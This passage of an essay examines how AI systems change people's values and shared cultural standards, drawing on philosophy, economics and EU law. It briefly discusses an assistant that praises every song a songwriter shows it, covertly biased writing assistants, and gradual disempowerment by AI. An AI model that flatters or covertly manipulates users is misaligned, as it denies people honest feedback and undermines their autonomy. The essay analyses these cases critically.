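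Requiring every change to be reversible also seems too strict. Someone can decide to have a child after careful thought, even though the decision can't be undone afterward. On the other hand, the test would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. People who care mainly about results may find that absurd, but a company that could press such a button could also change people's values in other ways.

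### Would people approve if they knew how it happened?

A simpler test is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad they changed, but a yes is weak evidence that the change was acceptable, because successful manipulation also produces approval. Elsa would say yes, because the cult has taught her to love jazz and perhaps to be grateful for it. Regret is more informative, because it appears despite whatever the influence did to prevent it.

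The philosopher John Christman tries to fix this weakness by considering a person's history. He started from theories on which people are autonomous, or govern themselves, if they endorse their own desires (Quante 2012, *Autonomous by default*). The smoker who wants not to want cigarettes fails this condition. Christman also required that people be able to accept a desire in light of how they acquired it.

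In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman imagines a woman who remains devoted to revolutionary politics only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her, though she has forgotten it. If learning this would make her disavow her politics, she isn't autonomous in holding them. But people can be autonomous without approving of everything that shaped them. Someone may think her parents were too strict and still accept how she turned out.

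*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020) quotes an earlier version of the test, which people fail if they resisted a desire as it developed, or would have resisted it if they had paid attention. A child who hated piano lessons but grew up to love the piano might fail that version and pass the later one.

Christman's test could reject Elsa's approval, because reflection doesn't count if its result is guaranteed by something such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves little room for questions. But Christman accepts that everyone's reflection is somewhat distorted. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, for example, Jude persuades himself that his love for his cousin is only friendly concern. Someone therefore has to decide which distortions are serious enough to matter. This would be especially difficult for a person who had spent years reflecting on life with the help of a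 chatbot.

Christman's test is more lenient than Ammann's in another respect. According to a review of his later book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people can be autonomous even if they can't give up their deepest commitments. A musician who couldn't imagine life without music might pass, as long as reflection didn't make them feel alienated from it.

Researchers could approximate Christman's test by telling people how a system had influenced them and asking whether they wanted to keep the change. The answers would need careful interpretation, because people may stick with a change they have not truly accepted. This may be true of some patients in the experiment by Halpern and colleagues, nearly all of whom kept their choice of treatment after learning how a form had influenced it.

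### Did the change make life better?

Outcome tests measure what happened to people's health, knowledge or friendships. They can detect a problem in someone who has learned to be content with very little, which an approval test would miss. But somebody has to choose the outcomes, and people may disagree about them for the same reasons they disagree about the change. Elsa's cult would also pass a test based only on outcomes if it made its members healthy and sociable enough.

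Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good. A change would then be justified if new information or experience gave people reason to revise those beliefs. For example, people can discover unforeseen consequences of a technology after using it for decades. This test would distinguish learning from habit, but it works less well if an AI system selects the experiences. Someone who has heard only the songs a music service promotes has learned about music from a biased sample.

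### Five conditions on AI influence

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas. They want an AI system to pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions.

| Condition | What the system must do | A possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit conflict between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values | Compare how each would rank the same options |
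| Reflective endorsement | Avoid outcomes that the person would reject at the end | Ask what they would have changed |
| Bounded influence | Limit how far and how fast it shifts preferences | Compare its users with people who use something else |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid increasing factual errors that affect preferences | Check users' predictions against events |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Protect people's options when it is unsure what they want | Estimate how much their choices still affect their future |

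Bounded influence has the clearest formula. Let Δ(t) be the distance between a person's expected preferences at time t with the system and with some alternative, called the baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

where δ and B are limits that somebody has to set. They intend δ to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits its size. Suppose a listener would rate jazz 2 out of 10 without a music service. One service raises the rating by a point a month for six months, so the gaps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which total 21. Another raises it by 4 points in the first month and then stops, so the gap is 4 every month and the total is 24. If δ is 5 and B is 30, the gradual service breaks the rule in month six, while the sudden one never does. Limiting how much Δ(t) can grow from one month to the next would fix this.

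The formula also compares averages. A service that was equally likely to raise the listener's rating by 2 points or lower it by 2 would leave the expected rating unchanged. Its measured influence would be zero, even though it was certain to change the listener.

Inner coherence has a different weakness. Suppose a listener values opera above ballads and ballads above jingles, but their urges run in the reverse order. A system could remove the conflict by helping them enjoy opera or by persuading them that jingles are all anyone needs, and the coherence condition doesn't distinguish between the two.

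Researchers could use randomised experiments to measure how far a system shifts users' preferences on average, though not what any particular user would otherwise have become. Factual errors are easier to check. If a songwriter predicts a 90% chance of a booking that never comes, the squared error is 0.81, whereas a prediction of 20% would have given 0.04. Scoring many predictions this way would show whether an assistant was making its users less realistic.

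Reflective endorsement is easy to ask about, but Elsa's case shows its flaw. Empowerment is probably the hardest to measure, because it includes both the options available to people and their ability to develop new beliefs and preferences. Kanwal and Tran describe their framework as a starting point and don't specify the limits, the baseline or most of the measurements.

### A fan, a reader and a songwriter

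Applying the tests to three people shows how much the tests' results differ. A video service turns a casual listener into an obsessed jazz fan over a weekend. Kanwal and Tran attribute this kind of change to YouTube. An AI tutor teaches a pupil to enjoy difficult novels over two years. An assistant praises every song that a songwriter shows it.

| Test | Jazz fan | Pupil | Songwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
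| Steering | Unclear, since the fan can stop but may not notice the influence | Passes if the pupil can question the lessons and stop | Unclear, since praise gives little reason to stop |
| Later approval | Probably passes | Probably passes, but perhaps only years later | Probably passes |
| Approval in light of history | Depends on how the fan reacts to learning how the service works | Probably passes | Probably fails once the songwriter learns that the assistant praises everything |
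| Outcome | Depends on what jazz adds and replaces | Probably passes | Fails if the songs get worse |
| Bounded influence | Fails if the limits are strict | Depends on the baseline | May pass, because preferences hardly change |

The songwriter's case shows why limiting preference change isn't enough. The assistant may leave the songwriter's ambitions unchanged but take away the criticism the songwriter needs to improve. Asking whether the songwriter approves afterward won't reveal the problem, because they enjoy the praise. Comparing their expectations with their bookings might reveal it, and so might asking other musicians about the songs.

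The tutor does worst on some tests that the flattering assistant passes. Halfway through, the pupil may value difficult novels but still want to read comics, which increases inner conflict. The tutor also changes the pupil's preferences a great deal compared with having no tutor. Kanwal and Tran therefore suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for education. Against that baseline, an AI tutor that taught equally well would have little extra influence. But choosing it assumes that human teaching is an acceptable influence.

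How the tutor teaches also matters. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) worries about AI systems that nudge people, influencing their choices without removing any options. A tutor might nudge a pupil by always putting novels at the top of the screen. Koralus would prefer it to ask questions, as Socrates did, and leave the judgement to the pupil. It could ask why a chapter seemed dull and what the pupil thinks the author was trying to do.

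Koralus acknowledges that nudges are less powerful than people often assume, and cites an analysis that found no remaining evidence that they work after correcting for publication bias. Questions can also steer people, as leading questions do. But a pupil who has had to give reasons in answer to a tutor's questions is better prepared to disagree with the tutor.

Later approval is the least useful of these tests by itself, because people may approve of both the tutor and the flatterer. Telling people how a system influenced them and checking how it affected their beliefs would better separate these two cases. The jazz fan's case would remain uncertain, perhaps rightly, because a sudden passion for jazz may be a lucky discovery or the start of a compulsion, and it can take months to find out which.

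### From one person to a whole town

A shared standard can change even if nobody's own values do. Van de Poel cites Bicchieri's example of female genital cutting in countries such as Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, where the practice is widespread although surveys show low support for it. People may go along with it because they believe others expect them to. If they learned how many of their neighbours also disapproved, they could abandon the standard without changing their minds about the practice. Ammann's and Christman's tests would not apply to such a change, because they are tests of changes in people's own values.

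The reverse can happen too. Every resident of the town might freely choose songs with catchy openings and approve of the choice on reflection. But a resident who later wants to return to waltzes can reverse only their own change, not the town's, and they still need musicians and dance partners.

A collective version of Ammann's test would be whether residents can notice that their standard is changing, object publicly, and try an alternative together. They could do this without the service's help, but the service could make it easier by publishing how its rankings have changed and letting a dance hall or school choose different ones.

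Requiring everyone to agree to a change in values would be a mistake, because male bandleaders could then have vetoed the change that let women lead bands. Nickel describes a better approach by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who counts a change as progress if it makes a set of values more acceptable to dissidents in an ideal conversation. The women whom the old standard excluded would have had a say in that conversation. But no town can hold an ideal conversation. Kitcher also treats serious, lasting disagreement as a lack of progress, though a town that keeps arguing about music may be doing better than one that has stopped.

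Christman connects individual autonomy to politics through the liberal idea that a government is legitimate only if its citizens can freely endorse it. Unlike citizens, who can vote a government out, listeners have no vote on a company's ranking algorithm, and leaving the service is a weak substitute if everyone else stays.

Averages are also more misleading for groups. If a service makes one neighbourhood value waltzes more and another value them less by the same amount, the town's average stays the same but the town loses its shared standard. Kanwal and Tran recognise that their problem becomes harder when people influence one another, and leave that case for future work.

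Children who have grown up with the service, like Nickel's teenagers on the early internet, may have no earlier values to compare with their present ones. Asking whether they approve of their tastes would reveal little if they had never known anything else. A school could teach them to waltz for a term and let them argue about it with their grandparents before asking them.

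## Is the erosion of shared standards a distinct harm to society?

An AI system's influence on each resident of the imaginary town could pass every test of acceptability and still damage the standard they share. Some scholars think that laws built around individual victims overlook such damage. Sceptics think "erosion of shared standards" is a new name for already recognised harms such as manipulation and misinformation.

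### The case for a distinct harm

Suppose the residents of a town used to argue about songs on their way home from the dance hall, and learned from those arguments which songs were worth hearing again. Now they each ask an AI assistant instead. It is honest, gives reasons, explains how it works, and fits its advice to what each person cares about. Everyone likes it, and anyone can stop using it. Ten years later, nobody argues about songs. If someone complains that a song has lazy lyrics, their neighbours no longer see why that should matter to them. The town's shared standard has fragmented, even though the assistant hasn't cheated anyone.

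An argument that this is a distinct harm might run as follows:

1. A shared standard is a public good for the people who use it.
2. An AI system can damage a shared standard while treating each person acceptably.
3. The damage can take away people's means of noticing it.
4. No familiar kind of harm covers damage with all these features.
5. So the erosion of a shared standard can be a distinct harm to society.

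Economists call something a public good, such as street lighting, if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Using a standard doesn't use it up, and may strengthen it, because neighbours learn from one another's criticism. But some standards exclude people, as the town's standards once excluded women bandleaders, so a standard is a public good only for people who can use it and argue about it.

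It is plausible that the erosion of shared standards can make that erosion harder to notice, though rarely impossible. People usually find out that songs have got worse by judging them, so if they stop judging the lyrics, lazy lyrics stop bothering them. But old recordings and reviews survive, visitors from other towns may notice the difference, and researchers can repeat old surveys.

### Do familiar harms already cover it?

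Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but many definitions involve influence that bypasses people's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. The secretly biased writing assistants that Jakesch and colleagues tested would probably count as manipulation. The town's assistant wouldn't, because it gives people reasons and doesn't hide what it is doing.

Loss of autonomy comes closer to covering the town's case. The residents would probably pass Christman's test, but some philosophers think that autonomy depends on a person's social relations, a view that Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's *Relational Autonomy* (2000) made well known. If it depends on having neighbours who answer back, the residents have lost some autonomy. A sceptic can then cover the town's case, but only by making a shared practice part of what autonomy means.

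The concept of misinformation covers less of this case, because the assistant tells nobody anything false. A survey in the local newspaper could fix the problem if residents had merely misjudged what their neighbours care about, but it wouldn't help if people had really stopped caring. Homogenisation doesn't fit either, because the residents' judgments have become less alike.

The sceptic can best explain the harm as an ordinary externality. Suppose the town has 100 residents. Knowing which songs to hear again is worth 4 points to each of them, and the effort of joining the arguments takes away 3 points. Each person who joins also sharpens everyone's judgment and encourages the bands to try harder, which is worth 0.1 points to every resident, including the person who joined.

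Before the assistant arrived, joining brought a resident 4.1 points for 3 points of effort. Everyone joined, so each resident had 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. The assistant now gives each resident the 4 points without any effort, so joining brings only 0.1 points for the same 3 points of effort. Everyone therefore stops joining, and each resident has only those 4 points.

Each resident made a sensible choice, yet all of them are 7 points worse off. This resembles the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found on campuses, and economists can describe it with existing concepts. They could ask residents how much they would pay to have the arguments back.

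Suppose the residents gradually stop caring about sharp judgment and inventive bands, so the 10 points fall to zero. By their new values, bringing back the arguments would leave each of them with 4 − 3 = 1 point, compared with the 4 they have now, so they would pay to keep things as they are. In the economists' accounts, a loss of 7 has become a gain of 3, although nobody has repaired anything.

Environmental damage can have a similar effect. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, and so overlooks a long decline. Biologists can count fish without deciding what is normal, but nobody can measure how good a town's songs are without some standard.

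The erosion of a standard is therefore best understood as an externality that can also change the values people would use to judge the harm. It isn't a wholly new kind of harm, but detecting it requires evidence that an ordinary survey of people's preferences won't provide. Where people's values haven't changed, it is clearer to call the harm an externality.

### Worse off by which values?

According to the influential counterfactual comparative account, an event harms people if they would have been better off without it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this account to study AI systems that people treat as friends or partners. It compares life with a companion to life without one and to life with a more responsibly designed one.

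The account works well if the measure of "better off" stays the same. In the town, it changes.

| | Town with arguments | Town with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| By the values people held before | 11 | 4 |
| By the values people hold now | 1 | 4 |

The change is harmful by the old values but beneficial by the new ones. If each town is judged by its own residents' values, the scores are 11 and 4, which suggests a harm. But if the residents had also grown fond of the assistant and valued its companionship at 8 points, the second score would be 12, which suggests a benefit. By this method, a company could avoid a finding of harm by making people like its product enough.

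Even with a fixed measure, the account is hard to apply when a competitor would have had the same effect, or when the effects last for generations. If a competitor would have launched the same assistant a month later, the town would have ended up much the same without the first company, and each company could excuse itself by pointing to the other. The comparison with a more responsible design helps here, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't excuse a company's own. Effects across generations are harder to deal with. Some couples in the town met while arguing about songs. Without the arguments, different couples meet and have different children. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed if the arguments had continued, so hardly anyone can claim to be worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

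Judging a change only by the values people held before it would repair the measure, but could count the arrival of women bandleaders as a harm. A list of basic goods such as health and friendship, like Nussbaum's, would be fairer. It would detect the harm from an assistant that made people lonely, but not the loss in a town whose residents are healthy, sociable and uninterested in one another's reasons. Counting a change as a harm only if it is worse by both the old and the new values would miss that loss too, since the two rows of the table give different results.

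A better repair is to consider what people can do rather than how satisfied they are. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, follows the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. Residents arguably have an interest in being able to criticise their standard and change it together, whatever the standard is. The women who wanted to lead bands needed this ability most. Residents who feel no need of it now might need it later if they come to dislike how the town judges them. Measuring a setback to this interest doesn't require deciding whether the old songs were better.

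The word "wrongful" is hard to apply here, because the assistant treats everyone acceptably. Smuha's comparison with pollution suggests an answer. One car's exhaust may be harmless, and its driver may do nothing wrong, but a manufacturer that knows what a million cars do to the air and takes no precautions is at fault. A company could also be at fault if it never checks the combined effect of a million acceptable conversations.

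### Can a society be the victim?

Smuha distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm using the example of a biased facial recognition system. The system causes individual harm when it leads to discrimination against a person of colour. It causes collective harm when it does this to many people, because collective harm is the sum of the harms to a group's members. It causes societal harm because everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

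A societal interest in shared standards needn't belong to anything beyond the residents. A sceptic may find society suspiciously abstract as a third victim, because governments have often appealed to its interests to silence people. A town council with the power to protect the local standard of music might well have used it to exclude women bandleaders. But the songwriter who can no longer get useful criticism has lost something, and so has the listener who would have learned from the arguments. They can only hold this interest together, just as a conversation needs more than one person.

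Individual residents are also unlikely to complain, for reasons Smuha identifies. They may not know about the harm or be able to trace its cause. Each instance may be too small to justify the trouble, and in the town, each neighbour loses only 0.1 points when someone stops arguing. People may also accept a practice because they benefit from it, even though others bear some of the harm. These are good reasons not to rely on individual complaints, but they don't establish that a harm has occurred, since complaints would also be rare if nothing were wrong.

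### When culture depends less on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect AI to do more than repeat earlier changes in taste. It treats ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. Until now they could spread only through people. A useful recipe spread partly because it helped the people who used it, and a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this dependence on people protected them imperfectly. But once AI systems can create, select and pass on culture themselves, a practice may be able to spread because AI systems process it easily, even if people don't thrive on it.

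One example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make models from other companies behave similarly. This is some evidence that a pattern can persist through AI systems. But people shared Sydney's conversations because they found it fascinating, so much of the selection still depended on human tastes.

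Kulveit and colleagues recognise that culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it, but think it is still possible to analyse how a culture affects human welfare. This view is convincing for a creed that ruins its followers, but less so for the town, whose residents are doing well. The town better fits a milder scenario in which human culture flourishes but loses influence, as Kulveit and colleagues think has happened to many Indigenous cultures in North America. They don't consider this obviously bad in itself, but worry that it would leave people less able to steer their culture. This worry is close to the interest in being able to criticise and change a standard.

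The forecast remains speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. AI has advanced quickly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, but better AI doesn't by itself mean that people will stop choosing their own songs.

Knox and colleagues describe a more specific mechanism, which they call reduced human social influence. People influence their friends, who influence other friends. If AI companions replace some of those friends, people influence one another less, and there may be less pressure to change a norm. Suppose each resident has ten confidants, and anyone who takes up an unusual dance has a 15% chance of persuading each of them. On average they persuade 1.5 people, so the dance can spread. If companions that never pass on a dance replace four of the ten, the average falls to 0.9 and the dance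 dies out, even among residents without companions.

A companion could also do the opposite and help the neighbours' new dance spread by telling its user about it. Like other chatbots, companions could make people either more or less alike. Knox and colleagues doubt that the two effects would cancel out, but researchers would have to measure both. Many people could already be affected. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that 52% of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month.

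They present their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test. They also classify reduced human social influence as an instrumental harm, one that matters because of its effects, such as less help for people who are suffering. A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the erosion of shared standards is a distinct harm.

### What European law covers

In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, Lund argues that European Union rules tend to miss the gradual, cumulative effects of lawful AI systems because they focus on technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals. The EU's two most relevant laws largely support this argument.

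The AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) breaks the prohibition into several elements, all of which must be present for it to apply.

| Element | Does the town's assistant meet it? |
|---|---|
| Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | No |
| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Doubtful, though behaviour has changed |
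| Appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | No, since it informs them |
| Decisions they would not otherwise have made | Probably |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Disputed |

The ban therefore doesn't apply to the assistant, though it could apply to a system that eroded a standard by deceiving people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

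The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes don't address the erosion of shared standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amendments also postponed many obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

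The Digital Services Act is more promising because it requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include negative effects on civic discourse, elections, fundamental rights, public health and people's wellbeing. Civic discourse might include a shared standard of political evidence, but probably not one for dance music.

The European Commission's recent cases concern more familiar harms. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how features such as infinite scroll could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the Commission made another preliminary finding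 about "rabbit holes" of similar videos on subjects such as sadness and body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). If it confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026).

Even so, the November case suggests how the law could deal with cumulative effects. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) points out that repeated exposure may be harmful even if every video follows TikTok's rules. TikTok says it avoids recommending too many similar videos in a row, but Isola found that its risk report doesn't specify how much repetition it allows. The report's evidence includes the number of rule-breaking videos TikTok removed, but that number can't show whether people still see one permitted video after another on the same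 theme.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty digital obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Isola expects it to require controls for switching off features such as autoplay. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. But the town's assistant needn't be addictive, and *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the proposal would protect people who use AI agents.

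American lawsuits over AI companions depend on identifiable victims. Knox and colleagues report that such suits face many obstacles. In earlier cases, for example, video game makers successfully blamed players' existing tendencies rather than the games.

### What a regulator would have to prove

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission could show that a platform failed to assess a foreseeable risk diligently, or to take effective measures against it, without proving that the platform had already eroded a standard. But the Commission would first have to explain why the risk was foreseeable and which protected interest it threatened.

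To prove that erosion had happened, a regulator would need to identify the standard, the group that shared it and the form of damage, and would need evidence from before the AI system arrived. Suppose that residents of several towns once gave some weight to 70% of their neighbours' reasons for liking a song. Five years later, the figure is 45% in towns that adopted an AI assistant and 60% in similar towns that didn't. That is a fall of 25 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the assistant is estimated to have lowered the figure by 15 points. The estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It would be too low if the assistant also lowered the figure in towns that didn't use it, perhaps through visiting bands.

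The regulator would then have to show that the fall was damage rather than a harmless change of taste. It could test whether residents who disliked the town's standard could still get a hearing and persuade others to change it. Finally, it would have to connect the damage to a company's conduct, which is difficult if several companies' systems interact. Smuha calls this a "many hands" problem. The strongest evidence would come from an experiment with a safer design that the company could have used, such as an assistant that told people what their neighbours thought before giving its own opinion.

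No regulator could do much of this without earlier surveys, and companies have little reason to carry them out. Smuha's proposals, which draw on environmental law, would help. A public agency could monitor AI's effects on society, much as the European Environment Agency monitors pollution. Before releasing a system, developers could publish an assessment of its likely effects and invite comments. The law could let people challenge public decisions about AI without proving that they had been personally harmed.

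Smuha acknowledges that abstract interests are harder to measure than oil spills, but notes that researchers already break the rule of law into parts and rate countries on each. An official score for shared standards would risk value capture, so an agency should publish several measures without combining them into a total score, and change the questions from time to time.

Lund wants better enforcement of existing laws, including better access to data, rather than new legislation. That is a sensible start for political and civic standards, which the Digital Services Act may already cover. For standards in music, craft or scholarship, the evidence would support funding surveys but not yet bans. A regulator that tried to decide which songs were good would also threaten the residents' ability to decide for themselves.
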